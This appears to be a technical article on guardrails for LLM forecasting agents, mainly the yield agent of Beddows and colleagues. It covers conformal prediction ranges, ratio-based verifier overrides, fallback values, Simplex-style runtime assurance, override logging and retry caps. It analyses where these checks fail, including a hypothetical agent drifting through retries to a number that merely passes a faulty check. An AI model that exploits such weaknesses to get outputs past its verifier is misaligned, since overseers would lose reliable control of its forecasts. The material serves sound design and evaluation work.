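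The method relies on the same ranking argument as before. If the errors are exchangeable, the new error exceeds the largest of nine past errors with probability 1/10, so a range set by that largest error has 90% coverage. With eight past errors, the formula for 90% coverage requires the ninth smallest, which does not exist. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026) explains that the range is infinite whenever 1/(m + 1) is greater than α, where m is the number of past errors. Three past errors can support at most 75% coverage, and a 99% range needs at least 99. Short histories still let everything through, as in the yield agent, but here the chosen coverage determines the minimum number of past errors.

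This method also avoids dividing by the last yield, so zeros cause no trouble. But the margin is 260 kg all year, which is far too wide for the off-season. It would allow a false burst of 200 kg in January.

The stated coverage is an average over many possible sets of past errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that the coverage for any one set is random. With nine independent errors, there is a 0.8⁹, or about 13%, chance that all nine come from the smallest 80% of possible errors, which would put the true coverage below 80%. With 100 errors, the coverage of a nominal 90% range still varies with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) finds even this spread too wide for the usual guarantee to be informative, and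 proposes a different choice of percentile for small samples.

Forecast errors in a time series are also rarely exchangeable, since one bad week often follows another. In *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, Sabashvili (2026) tested several versions of conformal prediction on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, with forecasts up to 12 months ahead. Some reached the 90% coverage target, but three fell short. A simple version best balanced coverage and narrow ranges. It keeps a separate list of errors for each forecast distance, so the range for a six-month forecast never depends on one-month errors. A standard formula that assumes normally distributed errors also reached the target and ranked second, so conformal prediction is not always much of an improvement.

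### Limits that adapt to recent errors

If the forecasting model gets worse, a fixed list of old errors gives ranges that are too narrow. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting α after every observation:

new α = old α + γ × (target α − miss)

The miss is 1 if the actual value was outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 0.10 and γ = 0.05, one miss lowers α from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next range is set for 94.5% coverage. Each hit raises α by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss, which matches a miss rate of one in ten.

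Over a long period, this rule brings the miss rate to the target whatever happens to the data. Oancea states that after T forecasts, the average miss rate differs from the target by at most (1 + 2γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.05, this bound is 2.2 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts, but after 52 weekly forecasts it is 42 percentage points, which is too loose to guarantee much.

A larger γ gives a tighter bound but makes the range unstable. Even with γ = 0.05, two misses in a row lower α to 0.01. A plot with 19 past errors would then have an infinite range, because 1/20 is greater than 0.01. The clamp would stop working just when the forecasts were at their worst. A system that uses adaptive limits on short records therefore needs a fixed outer limit as well.

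Another option is to weight past errors by how recent they are and how closely their conditions resemble the present. Oancea combined this weighting with an adaptive α. In a test on 48 economic and financial series, including the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023, the combined method's coverage stayed closest to the 90% target, and was 80.7% on its worst series. A competing method produced narrower ranges, but its coverage fell to 75.0% on its worst series and was below 80% on five. The weights accounted for only a small part of the improvement.

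Weighting recent errors more heavily also reduces the amount of usable data. If each error counts for 10% less than the one after it, even an endless record is equivalent to only about 19 equally weighted errors. That is enough for a 90% range but not for a 99% one.

Jin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, select similar situations instead of recent ones. Their method has four steps:

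1. The software describes the current situation with a list of numbers taken from the forecasting model and finds the most similar past situations (64 by default).
2. It looks at the errors in those situations, keeping the cases where the actual value was above the forecast separate from those where it was below. A high percentile of each group gives an upper and a lower margin.
3. It tests these margins on a set of past forecasts by dividing each error by the margin on its side. The 90th percentile of these ratios, for a 90% range, is the correction factor.
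4. It multiplies both margins by the correction factor. A factor of 1.1, for example, means that the margins were about 10% too narrow.

For the declining strawberry plot, suppose the baseline has often been far too high in similar late-season weeks but rarely too low. The lower margin might be 400 kg and the upper margin 50 kg. With a correction factor of 1.1, the range around the baseline of 900 kg is 460 to 955 kg. The agent's revised forecast of 508 kg falls within this range, whereas the fixed margin of 260 kg would have blocked it. An increase to 1,000 kg, which the fixed margin would have allowed, falls outside the range.

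Jin and colleagues tested the method on air pollution, solar radiation, wind power and electricity data with two forecasting models. For a 90% target, average coverage was between 90.2% and 92.0% in all eight combinations of dataset and model. The solar data most resemble a seasonal crop because they return to zero every night. With one of the models, split conformal prediction covered 91.5% of the solar values with an average range width of 35.2, while the new method covered 90.4% with an average width of 18.3. It did this by making the ranges about 21 times as wide for the hardest tenth of the forecasts as for the easiest tenth, whereas split conformal prediction gives every forecast the same width.

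The correction factor was necessary, because without it coverage on the air pollution data fell to 88.7% with one forecasting model and 87.0% with the other. Similar past situations are evidently a good guide to the shape of the range but not always to its size.

These results may not carry over to a farm with three seasons of records. The shortest series tested had 3,444 observations, with 40% used only to calibrate the ranges, while three years of weekly records contain about 156. The theoretical guarantee also weakens if the scaled errors change between the calibration period and later use. *RareCP* (Heurich, 2026) partly addresses this by treating gradual drift and distinct regimes as separate problems, but such methods still need past examples of each regime.

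Jin and colleagues evaluated the ranges as measures of uncertainty and did not use them to restrict an agent. The 90% figure means that the actual value falls outside the range in about 10% of all forecasts, but the share may be much higher among the forecasts that the agent tries to change drastically, especially if it has information that the model lacks. For example, if the agent correctly halves a forecast of ticket sales because of a holiday, the clamp would undo part of that revision.

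Developers also have to decide which errors the software should use to set the agent's limits. If it uses the errors of the revised forecasts, bad corrections will widen the limits and allow the agent to make larger corrections. Using the baseline's errors avoids this, and it gives the agent more room when the forecasting model is performing badly, which is when corrections are most likely to help.

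## Warning thresholds and hard overrides in the verifier

The yield agent's verifier judges a correction by the correction ratio R, which is the revised forecast divided by the baseline forecast. An R of 0.5, for example, means the agent halved the forecast. The verifier does not use past forecast errors to judge the correction.

Beddows and colleagues take the limits for R from the training data. For every training plot, the software divides each week's yield by the previous week's, then finds percentiles of all these ratios. If R lies between P01 and P05, or between P95 and P99, the verifier logs a warning and accepts the revised forecast. If R is below P01 or above P99, it overrides the agent. Regardless of R, it also overrides any positive forecast in the dormant season and any forecast above three times the historical maximum.

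The paper gives no values for the percentiles. Suppose that P01 is 0.25, P05 is 0.5, P95 is 2 and P99 is 4. For the invented strawberry plot, with its baseline of 900 kg, the ratio rule would then work like this:

| Revised forecast (kg) | R | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.20 | Overridden |
| 360 | 0.40 | Accepted with a warning |
| 508 | 0.56 | Accepted |
| 2,250 | 2.50 | Accepted with a warning |
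| 4,500 | 5.00 | Overridden |

### Limits from a different ratio

R compares two forecasts for the same week, while the percentiles describe how actual yields change from one week to the next. If a crop's yield often doubles within a week in June, the limits will be wide, even if the baseline forecasts are so accurate that no correction should exceed 10%. A crop with steady yields will have narrow limits, even if its baseline forecasts need large corrections.

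A developer therefore can't tell from the percentiles how often the verifier will step in. If R followed the same distribution as the weekly yield ratios, 8% of forecasts would trigger a warning and 2% an override. Beddows and colleagues' timing test on strawberries covered 2,193 forecasts (51 weeks for each of 43 plots), which would mean about 175 warnings and 44 overrides. But their tally of the agent's tool calls covers only 233 "non-trivial" forecasts. If only those reach the verifier, the figures would fall to about 19 warnings and 5 overrides. The paper does not report the actual counts.

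If the developers had used percentiles of R itself, a rule that overrides everything below P01 or above P99 would replace about 2% of corrections regardless of their quality, so even a correct count would not be an error rate.

Statistical agencies have used similar checks for decades. *Statistical Methods for Developing Ratio Edit Tolerances for Economic Data* (Thompson and Sigman, 1999) describes the ratio edit, in which software compares the ratio of two related survey figures with an upper and a lower limit, then either replaces a figure that fails or flags it for an analyst. *An Empirical Investigation into Macro Editing* (Thompson and Ozcoskun, 2007) evaluates such checks at the US Census Bureau with three rates: the share of good values flagged, the share of errors missed, and the hit rate, which is the share of flagged values that are errors. If 11 of the verifier's 44 overrides caught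 a bad correction, its hit rate would be 25%, and it would have replaced 33 good forecasts.

The end of the season causes another problem with the limits. When a plot's yield falls from 30 kg to zero, the weekly ratio is 0 / 30 = 0. A season with 15 weeks of fruit has 15 ratios with a non-zero denominator, and the last is always zero. Zeros make up about 7% of the ratios, so P01 and P05 are both zero. R cannot be negative, so the lower override could never trigger, and the agent could cut a forecast by 99% without a warning. P01 is zero in any season shorter than 100 weeks unless the code leaves out the zeros, and Beddows and colleagues do not say whether it does.

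The limits would be better based on the ratio of actual yield to forecast, which the system's bias-learning tool already computes. This ratio is the R that a perfect correction would have had. For the invented plot, the last three ratios were 0.91, 0.80 and 0.80. Percentiles of the ratio across many plots would show how large a correction the baseline forecasts have typically needed. As with conformal prediction, the forecasts would have to come from seasons outside the model's training data.

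The weekly yield ratios would still be useful for a different check, one that divides the revised forecast by the last observed yield. The range check is similar, but the agent can skip it.

### Bad baselines and small plots

The correct R gets further from 1 as the baseline forecast gets worse. If a plot will yield 1,000 kg, the correct R is 1.25 for a baseline of 800 kg and 10 for a baseline of 100 kg. The ratio rule is therefore most likely to block a correct revision when the baseline forecast is badly wrong.

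Suppose the baseline for the declining plot is 50 kg instead of 900 kg and the range check lets it through, as it would if yields often halve at that point in the season. The phase estimate is still 410 kg with a confidence of 0.8, so the revised forecast is 0.8 × 410 + 0.2 × 50 = 338 kg. R is 6.8, well above the P99 of 4, so the verifier overrides a good correction. If the plot then yields 410 kg, the agent's forecast is off by 72 kg and the baseline by 360 kg.

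The ratio rule can limit only the error that the agent adds, so it never triggers when the agent leaves a bad baseline unchanged. If the agent had accepted the original 900 kg, R would have been 1 and the forecast would have passed without a warning, even though it was more than double the eventual yield.

The paper doesn't specify what value replaces a correction that breaches the ratio limits. It mentions "predefined safe boundaries" but defines only one, the historical maximum, which makes no sense as a replacement for a forecast that is too low. Anyone who copies the design has to choose the replacement, and the choice makes a large difference. Resetting R to its limit of 4 would give 200 kg, whereas returning to the baseline would give 50 kg.

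Small numbers also produce extreme ratios. Changing a forecast from 10 to 50 kg gives an R of 5, while changing one from 1,000 to 2,000 kg gives an R of 2, though the second change is 25 times as large in kilograms. Thompson and Ozcoskun describe the same problem in economic surveys: a single set of limits flags too many small units and too few large ones. One remedy they tested, the Hidiroglou-Berthelot edit, turns each ratio into a score that takes size into account:

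- If R is at least m, the median ratio, then s = R/m − 1. If R is below m, then s = 1 − m/R. With a median of 1, doubling gives s = 1 and halving gives s = −1, so increases and decreases count equally.
- The score is s multiplied by the larger of the two values raised to a power U between 0 and 1. They used 0.3 and 0.5.

With m = 1 and U = 0.5, the change from 10 to 50 kg scores 4 × √50 ≈ 28, and the change from 1,000 to 2,000 kg scores 1 × √2,000 ≈ 45. The larger change in kilograms now ranks as more suspicious. The software then flags scores unusually far from the median score. Analysts still have to choose the cutoff, which the Census Bureau researchers did by trial and error.

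This method needs both values to be positive, so it doesn't work when the baseline is zero, which leaves R undefined. Zero baselines should be common for a seasonal crop, especially in the weeks around the start and end of the harvest, when an upward correction might be right. A simple solution is to add a small amount to both values. If the software adds 1 kg, raising a forecast from 0 to 5 kg gives an R of 6, while the R for the invented plot changes only from 0.564 to 0.565.

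### The dormant-season override

The second override removes positive forecasts when the crop is dormant, such as the 20 kg that remained after blending reduced a pre-season baseline of 200 kg. This is probably an important part of the verifier's role, which would fit the finding that removing the verifier mainly affected the scaled error on strawberries.

The ratio rule can conflict with this override. When the phase estimate is zero, the revised forecast is (1 − c) × the baseline, so R is 1 − c whatever the baseline. R is therefore 0.10 before the season, or 0.15 for an isolated spike, and between 0.05 and 0.20 after it. With a P01 of 0.25, all these corrections would breach the ratio limit. If the ratio rule resets R to 0.25, it raises the forecast from 20 to 50 kg. The final forecast is still zero if the dormant-season rule runs afterwards, but if the ratio rule runs last, it could restore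 some of the false burst of fruit that the agent had just removed. The dormant-season rule should therefore run last, or the ratio rule should not apply to dormant plots.

In writing about automatic error correction in official statistics, Sander Scholtus distinguishes hard edits from soft edits. A hard edit, such as the rule that profit equals turnover minus costs, must hold by definition, so any violation is an error. A soft edit flags values that are implausible but occasionally correct, such as a profit above 60% of turnover. Software that treats soft edits as hard ones will sometimes replace correct values.

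The yield agent's ratio limits are soft edits that the verifier enforces as hard ones. The dormant-season rule looks more like a hard edit, since strawberry plants cannot produce fruit before they flower. But the software has no information about flowers, so it has to infer dormancy from past yields or the calendar, and either method can be wrong. Beddows and colleagues do not state which one the verifier uses.

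If dormancy means that the plot has had no yield so far, the rule will fail at the start of every season. Suppose the harvest begins in week 20. Each forecast uses yields only up to two weeks before its target week, so the verifier would set the forecasts for weeks 20 and 21 to zero. The forecast for week 22 would be the first to use data from the harvest. A single week without picking in the middle of the season can cause a similar mistake, because the phase rules treat one zero week after harvest as the end of the season.

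A calendar rule avoids both errors but fails when spring comes early. A safer version would apply the override only if there has been no yield so far and the date is well before the earliest past harvest. The system already stores when the harvest started on each training plot.

### Three times the historical maximum

If the revised forecast is more than three times the highest yield in the training data, the third override resets it to that highest yield. If the highest yield is 5,000 kg, a forecast of 14,500 kg (2.9 times the maximum) passes, while one of 15,500 kg (3.1 times) becomes 5,000 kg. In this example, raising the agent's forecast by 7% lowers the final forecast by almost two-thirds. The range clamp produces the same kind of jump, but a much smaller one.

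The rule also gives small plots little protection, because the maximum comes from all the training plots together. Suppose a farm's largest plot once yielded 5,000 kg in a week, and a small plot has never yielded more than 100 kg. A forecast of 1,000 kg for the small plot would pass, even though it is ten times that plot's record. The rule would apply only to forecasts above 15,000 kg, or 150 times the record, and would then reset them to 5,000 kg, which is still 50 times the record. The ratio rule might not help either, because R is 1 if the 1,000 kg came from the forecasting model and the agent left it unchanged.

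Using each plot's own maximum would solve this for plots with a few years of records. For a new plot, the software could multiply the highest yield per acre on similar plots by the new plot's size, since the strawberry records include acreage.

### A true value above the limit

For a crop, a limit of three times the maximum is unlikely to block a correct forecast, because a plot can hold only so many plants. Many economic series have no such physical limit, so the same rule could block a correct forecast. One example is initial jobless claims, the number of new applications for unemployment insurance in the United States.

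According to the US Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2020), there were 3,283,000 initial claims in the week ending March 21, 2020, when businesses closed because of COVID-19. The previous week's figure was 282,000, and the previous record, set in October 1982, was 695,000. A perfect forecast would have exceeded three times that record (2,085,000), so the rule would have replaced it with 695,000.

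Some forecasters expected a number of this size. Before the release, the congressional Joint Economic Committee's *Thursday’s Initial Unemployment Claims Will Be Key for Estimating the Economic Impact* (2020) listed forecasts of 2.25 million from Goldman Sachs and 3.4 million from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank. Bloomberg News' *U.S. Jobless Claims Surged to Record 3.28 Million Last Week* (2020) reported a highest projection of 4.4 million. The rule would have reset all three forecasts to 695,000.

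The Economic Policy Institute's *State unemployment insurance initial claims predictions for week ending March 21* (2020) used a method that resembles what developers want from a language-model agent. Researchers collected news reports about claims in 35 states and Washington, D.C., and added up the projected numbers to get 2,630,000. These places had accounted for 77.5% of claims in the previous four weeks, so the national estimate was 2,630,000 / 0.775 ≈ 3,394,000, which was only 3% too high. A model that used only past claims could not have accounted for the closures.

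The ratio rule would also have blocked this forecast. With the previous week's 282,000 as the baseline, the forecast has an R of 12. The largest week-to-week rise in the preceding year was 34%, so limits based on that year's ratios would have been far lower.

Once the new record enters the historical data, the maximum rule becomes almost useless. The trigger rises to 9,849,000 weekly claims, about 45 times the average of 218,000 that the Joint Economic Committee reports for the six months before the crisis. A single data-entry error in the training records could weaken the rule in the same way. A threshold set at a high percentile would be less sensitive to one extreme value, but it would also have blocked the correct forecast in March 2020.

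### Choosing a fallback

After an override, the system must either use another value or go without a forecast. The table uses the jobless claims to compare these options for two weeks in which the maximum rule would have applied. The baseline is the previous week's claims. In the week ending March 7, 2020, claims were 211,000 and the baseline was 217,000. Suppose an agent misplaced a decimal point and revised this baseline to 2,170,000. For the week ending March 21, suppose it forecast 3,394,000, as the think tank did.

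| Value used | Error after a decimal mistake | Error after a sound forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's forecast, with no override | 1,959,000 | 111,000 |
| The trigger (2,085,000) | 1,874,000 | 1,198,000 |
| The past maximum (695,000) | 484,000 | 2,588,000 |
| The baseline (217,000 or 282,000) | 6,000 | 3,001,000 |

The three replacement values rank in opposite order for the two weeks, so the choice of fallback depends on how many of the overridden forecasts are sound. With these numbers, the baseline has the lowest average error if no more than about 51% are sound. Above that share, the trigger is best. The past maximum, which the yield agent uses, is never the best on average. Two weeks are too few to show which fallback is best for other series, but developers can do the same calculation with their own overrides.

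Resetting to a limit keeps the direction of the agent's correction and part of its size. This is useful if the agent tends to get the direction right but makes the correction too large. Like the range clamp, it is a poor choice for nonsense values.

A limit can take effect gradually. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) contrasts hard clamping, which leaves every value inside the range unchanged, with smooth clamping, which bends values gradually towards the limit. A common smooth function is tanh, which never exceeds 1. For a ratio limit of 4, a developer could take the logarithm of R to base 4, apply tanh, and convert the result back. An R of 2 becomes 1.90, an R of 4 becomes 2.87, and the result is always below 4. This avoids a jump but also shrinks ordinary corrections.

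Returning to the baseline removes the agent's influence completely, which is the obvious choice if the forecasting model is reliable and the agent is only occasionally useful. But for the yield agent, the baseline is often wrong. If the verifier rejects the leftover 20 kg before the season and returns to the baseline, the forecast becomes 200 kg.

When the software rejects an edit, the ticket-sales agent of Liao and colleagues keeps the last accepted value, or the baseline if no edit has passed yet. For example, if the software rejected a repeat of the Qingming edit, the forecast would stay at 863, which preserves the good first edit. This fallback can also preserve a mistake. If the agent wrongly halves a forecast and the software then rejects the edit that would undo this as a conflict, the forecast stays halved.

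The last option is to withhold the forecast and alert a person. In March 2020, an analyst who received such an alert could have read the same news reports as the think tank. Withholding the forecast works when overrides are rare and someone has time to check them. It is risky if other software uses the forecast automatically, because a program that schedules fruit pickers, for example, might treat a missing value as zero.

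### Simplex and the trusted backup

The idea of switching to a simple, trusted component comes from control engineering. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe the Simplex architecture, which lets engineers upgrade the control software of a running factory or radar system. New control software may perform better than the old but contain unknown bugs, so Simplex combines a complex controller with a simple safety controller. Other software checks whether the complex controller keeps the system within set limits, and the safety controller takes over if it does not.

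These checks cover inputs, outputs and the state of the plant, but not the internal workings of the complex controller. The yield agent's verifier likewise checks the number but not the reasoning behind it. Sha and colleagues demonstrated the architecture on a computer that balanced an inverted pendulum. Audience members could insert bugs of their choice into the control software without making the system perform worse.

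Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which an F-16 student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic backup system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up. The backup's operation did not depend on whether the primary controller was a human. Similarly, the verifier's rules in a forecasting agent do not depend on the language model, so a developer who replaces Llama with Qwen does not have to redesign the verifier.

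Engineers still use this approach for new types of controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex-style loop, with a monitor and a verified safe controller, for physical systems that rely on large AI models. It recommends using tests to calibrate the thresholds. The yield agent's ratio limits have no such calibration.

The comparison with forecasting is limited because engineers can often prove that a backup controller keeps a machine safe, but nobody can prove in advance that a baseline forecast is close to the truth. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) offer a partial solution in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their design uses checks while the system runs, so engineers don't have to verify the backup controller beforehand as they do in the original design, and the team proved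 that the new architecture is safe. In one case study, it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

A forecasting system can apply the same principle by testing the fallback before using it. If the verifier rejects the agent's forecast of 20 kg for a dormant plot, it should check the 200 kg baseline against the same rules. The baseline also fails, so the software tries a third candidate, such as the plot's typical yield for that week, which is zero. If every candidate fails, the software gives no forecast and alerts a person. Unlike the proof for aircraft, this guarantees only that the final number obeys the rules, not that it is accurate.

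### Keeping the overridden value

Whatever the fallback, the software should save the value it replaces. Temporal's developer guide *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* (2026) describes a comment moderation system that does this. A language model classifies each user comment as safe, in need of review, or blocked, and fixed rules then block any comment that contains contact details or banned words. In one example, the model rates a comment as safe, but a rule blocks it because it includes an email address. The final record contains the new verdict, a marker showing that a rule caused it, and the model's original verdict and reasoning.

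A useful record of a forecast would include the baseline, the agent's value, the final value, the rule that applied, its limit at the time, and the agent's evidence. Once the actual yield is known, the developers can check whether the agent's value or the replacement was closer. They need this comparison to calculate the verifier's hit rate or the share of overridden forecasts that were sound. If the log contains only the final values, they can't tell whether a rule mostly blocks good corrections or bad ones.

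The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole shows the value of this information. NASA's software flagged ozone readings below 180 Dobson units (a measure of the total ozone overhead) as possible errors but kept them. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) includes a letter from NASA's Richard McPeters correcting the popular story that NASA missed the hole because its software threw away unusually low readings. The threshold was reasonable because no reliable measurement had been that low before 1983.

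In July 1984, while processing data from the previous October, the team noticed a sudden increase in these flags. They compared the readings with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which reported a normal 300 units. The station's data later turned out to be wrong and the satellite's right. The faulty comparison delayed the team, and British scientists were the first to report the hole in a major journal, in May 1985.

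*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that the software estimated total ozone using 21 standard profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units, and could not reliably process readings far outside that range. As a result, it rejected a large amount of correct data over Antarctica. The team fixed this by extending the profiles to lower values and reprocessing the measurements, which was possible only because the original measurements still existed.

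The number of flags was as informative as the individual values. The instrument made about 50 million measurements a year, so some bad readings were inevitable, but random faults would not all appear over Antarctica in the same month. The same reasoning applies to overrides. If the verifier overrides 2% of forecasts at random, it should replace about one a week across 43 plots, and the chance of six or more in the same week is about 1 in 5,000. A cluster like that suggests a common cause, such as a heatwave, a faulty data feed or an outdated limit, and the software should alert someone. Clusters will be more common than this calculation suggests because plots on neighboring farms share the same weather, but they are still worth investigating.

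The log also affects what the agent learns. At regular intervals, the yield agent's language model reviews a summary of recent corrections and their effect on the error, then writes general advice that the software adds to all later prompts. If the summary presents the verifier's replacements as the agent's own corrections, the model may attribute the effect of an override to a tool, whether the override improved the forecast or replaced a good correction with a worse one. The summary should list the agent's correction and the verifier's replacement separately, with the error of each.

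## Caps on retries and self-correction

The verifier can replace a bad correction, and some agents can also redo it. Developers cap the number of retries because each one takes computing time and can make a good forecast worse.

The yield agent has two caps. The first limits the loop to ten passes per forecast, each with one call to the language model. The loop ends early if the model requests no more tools. If the loop reaches ten passes, the software accepts the last correction it computed. If a revised forecast fails the trajectory check, which compares it with the recent trend, the agent may adjust the correction. The second cap limits these adjustments to two per forecast.

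Beddows and colleagues describe the limit of ten as a safeguard for rare failures and report that most forecasts take two or three passes. Their call counts are hard to reconcile with this. The strawberry test used over 20,000 language-model calls for 2,193 forecasts, about nine each, and the corn test used over 20,000 for 1,908, more than ten each. Some calls happen outside the loop, such as the periodic reviews of recent corrections, but these should be few. The agent may therefore have reached its cap fairly often. If so, the rule for what to accept at the cap affects many ordinary forecasts.

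### The trajectory check

The check uses the last three observed yields, y1, y2 and y3, and their mean:

slope = (y3 − y1) / (2 × mean)

projection = y3 × (1 + slope)

The lower limit is 0.7 times the smaller of y3 and the projection. The upper limit is 1.3 times the larger of the two.

Yields of 100, 150 and 200 kg have a mean of 150 kg and a slope of 100 / 300 ≈ 0.33. The projection is 200 × 1.33 ≈ 267 kg, so the accepted range runs from 0.7 × 200 = 140 kg to 1.3 × 267 ≈ 347 kg. If a frost has just damaged the plants and the forecasting model, which uses weather data, correctly predicts a fall to 90 kg, the check flags the forecast because it is below 140 kg.

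The invented strawberry plot yielded 1,000, 800 and 640 kg in its last three observed weeks, which gives a slope of −0.22 and a range of 349 to 832 kg. The revised forecast of 508 kg passes, but the baseline of 900 kg would have failed.

The check also tests whether the correction fits the phase of the season. A downward correction while yields are rising counts as a contradiction, even if the result is within the range. A contradiction or an out-of-range result triggers a retry.

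The formula has some of the same weaknesses as the range clamp. It projects the trend one week ahead, but the forecasts look two weeks ahead. The upper limit is at most 3.25 times the last yield, reached when the two earlier yields were zero. If a crop doubles its yield every week, as it might early in the season, an accurate two-week forecast is four times the last yield, so it always fails.

If the last yield was zero, both limits are zero, so one midseason week without picking makes the check flag every positive forecast. If all three yields were zero, the slope is undefined.

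### What a retry can change

A retry repeats the blend with a new weight w, which the language model chooses:

revised forecast = w × phase estimate + (1 − w) × baseline forecast

Raising the weight on a retry can work well for a crop in decline. Suppose the baseline for the invented plot is 2,700 kg instead of 900 kg, and the agent skips the range check. The first blend gives 0.8 × 410 + 0.2 × 2,700 = 868 kg, which is above the limit of 832 kg. If the model raises the weight on the 410 kg figure to 0.85, the forecast falls to about 754 kg and passes.

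While yields are rising or at their peak, however, a retry can only return the baseline, because the phase estimate equals the baseline. If both are B, the formula gives w × B + (1 − w) × B = B for any weight w. In the frost example, the agent would retry twice and get 90 kg both times.

That outcome is harmless, but a retry can also undo a useful correction. Suppose the baseline for a growing plot is 300 kg, and the agent has learned that the model forecasts too high, so it applies a bias multiplier of 0.8 to get 240 kg. Because yields are rising, the check may flag this downward correction. The retry formula has no bias multiplier, so it returns the forecast to 300 kg. The same would happen in a continuous dataset, where the phase estimate always equals the baseline.

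A simple fix is to skip the retry whenever the phase estimate equals the baseline. The software could then keep the first correction or send the forecast to a person.

### Cost, endless loops and drift

The forecasting model alone took 31 seconds to produce all the strawberry forecasts. Adding the agent raised this to 2.83 hours, about 325 times as long. Each call to the language model took about half a second and used 867 tokens on average, so the whole test used over 17 million tokens.

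Whether computing time matters depends on the number of forecasts. The test covered almost a year of weekly forecasts for 43 plots, and the agent needed about 4.6 seconds for each one. A grower with 43 plots would wait just over three minutes a week. A retailer that forecasts sales of 100,000 products every day would need more than five days to compute each day's forecasts, unless it ran many agents in parallel. A cap on passes limits the longest time a forecast can take, which makes it easier to plan capacity.

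Caps also prevent endless loops. In the frost example, every retry returns 90 kg and every check rejects it, so without a cap the agent could retry forever.

Another problem is drift, where repeated retries move the forecast away from a good answer. Suppose an agent can choose any number, and it correctly forecasts 90 kg after the frost. The check rejects this, so the agent tries 120 kg, which also fails, and then 145 kg, which passes. The check was wrong, and each retry made the forecast worse. Allowing more retries would make this more likely, because the agent would have more chances to find a number that passes.

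The yield agent's formula limits one source of drift by starting every retry from the phase estimate and the baseline, so errors do not build up across attempts.

### A model of accuracy after each round

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, propose a simple model of how accuracy changes when a language model repeatedly corrects its own answers. It depends on two rates:

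- The keep rate, k, is the chance that a right answer is still right after another round.
- The fix rate, f, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right.

If the accuracy before a round is A, the accuracy after it is A × k + (1 − A) × f. Repeating this calculation gives the accuracy after t rounds:

accuracy after t rounds = U − a^t × (U − initial accuracy)

Here a = k − f, and accuracy approaches the limit U = f / (1 − k + f). At this limit, each round spoils as many right answers as it fixes wrong ones, so accuracy stops changing. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by a.

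For example, if k is 0.9 and f is 0.4, then a is 0.5 and U is 0.4 / 0.5 = 80%. Each round closes half of the remaining gap, so two rounds achieve 75% of the possible gain and three achieve 87.5%. The table shows two starting points and a case in which a perfect checker protects every right answer (k = 1).

| Rounds | Start at 60% | Start at 90% | Start at 60%, perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 90% | 60% |
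| 1 | 70% | 85% | 76% |
| 2 | 75% | 82.5% | 86% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 81% | 91% |
| Limit | 80% | 80% | 100% |

When a model's initial accuracy is above the limit that repeated self-correction approaches, every extra round lowers accuracy. Yang and colleagues observed this with Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Asking the model "Are you sure?" made it change correct answers, and its accuracy fell towards the limit with each round.

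Their main experiments used eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on tasks such as math, coding and general knowledge. The researchers simply asked the question again for five rounds. They estimated the two rates from a single round, and the resulting curves closely matched the measured accuracy. They tested only some of the 64 combinations of model and task.

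Forecasts are rarely exactly right, so to apply the model to them, a developer could count a forecast as good if it is within, say, 10% of the actual value. The keep and fix rates then depend on both the check and the retry. Suppose the check flags 20% of good forecasts and 80% of bad ones, and a retry produces a good forecast half the time. The keep rate is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 and the fix rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, as in the table. If the check flagged only 5% of good forecasts, the limit would rise from 80% to 94%. Reducing false alarms can therefore help more than allowing extra retries.

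The rates may not stay constant, though. In the experiments, the model saw only its latest answer, whereas a forecasting agent usually sees its earlier tool results as well. Forecasts that are still bad after two retries are also likely to be the hardest ones, so the fix rate may fall.

### Rereading an answer and checking it against evidence

A language model that rereads its own answer gains no new information. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated self-review in six models, including the Llama 3.1 8B that Beddows and colleagues used. Each model reviewed its previous answers for up to five rounds. One set of questions was about what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and the other was about common misconceptions.

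When the models wrote answers in their own words, accuracy rose in the first one or two rounds, then leveled off or fell. Early rounds fixed many mistakes, but later rounds increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. When the models chose from a list of options, they rarely changed their answers, whether right or wrong. An agent that can write any number probably behaves more like the first case, and one that picks from a few fixed edits more like the second.

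The number of useful rounds also depends on the model. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and up to three rounds to correct their wrong answers.

| Model | Wrong answers | Fixed by one simple request to recheck | Fixed within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 27% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 29% | 61% |

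DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three, stopped improving after the first round, while the other two improved through the third. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, such as misunderstanding the problem, which are harder to fix than arithmetic errors. The evidence for this is weak because DeepSeek-Chat gave only 30 wrong answers.

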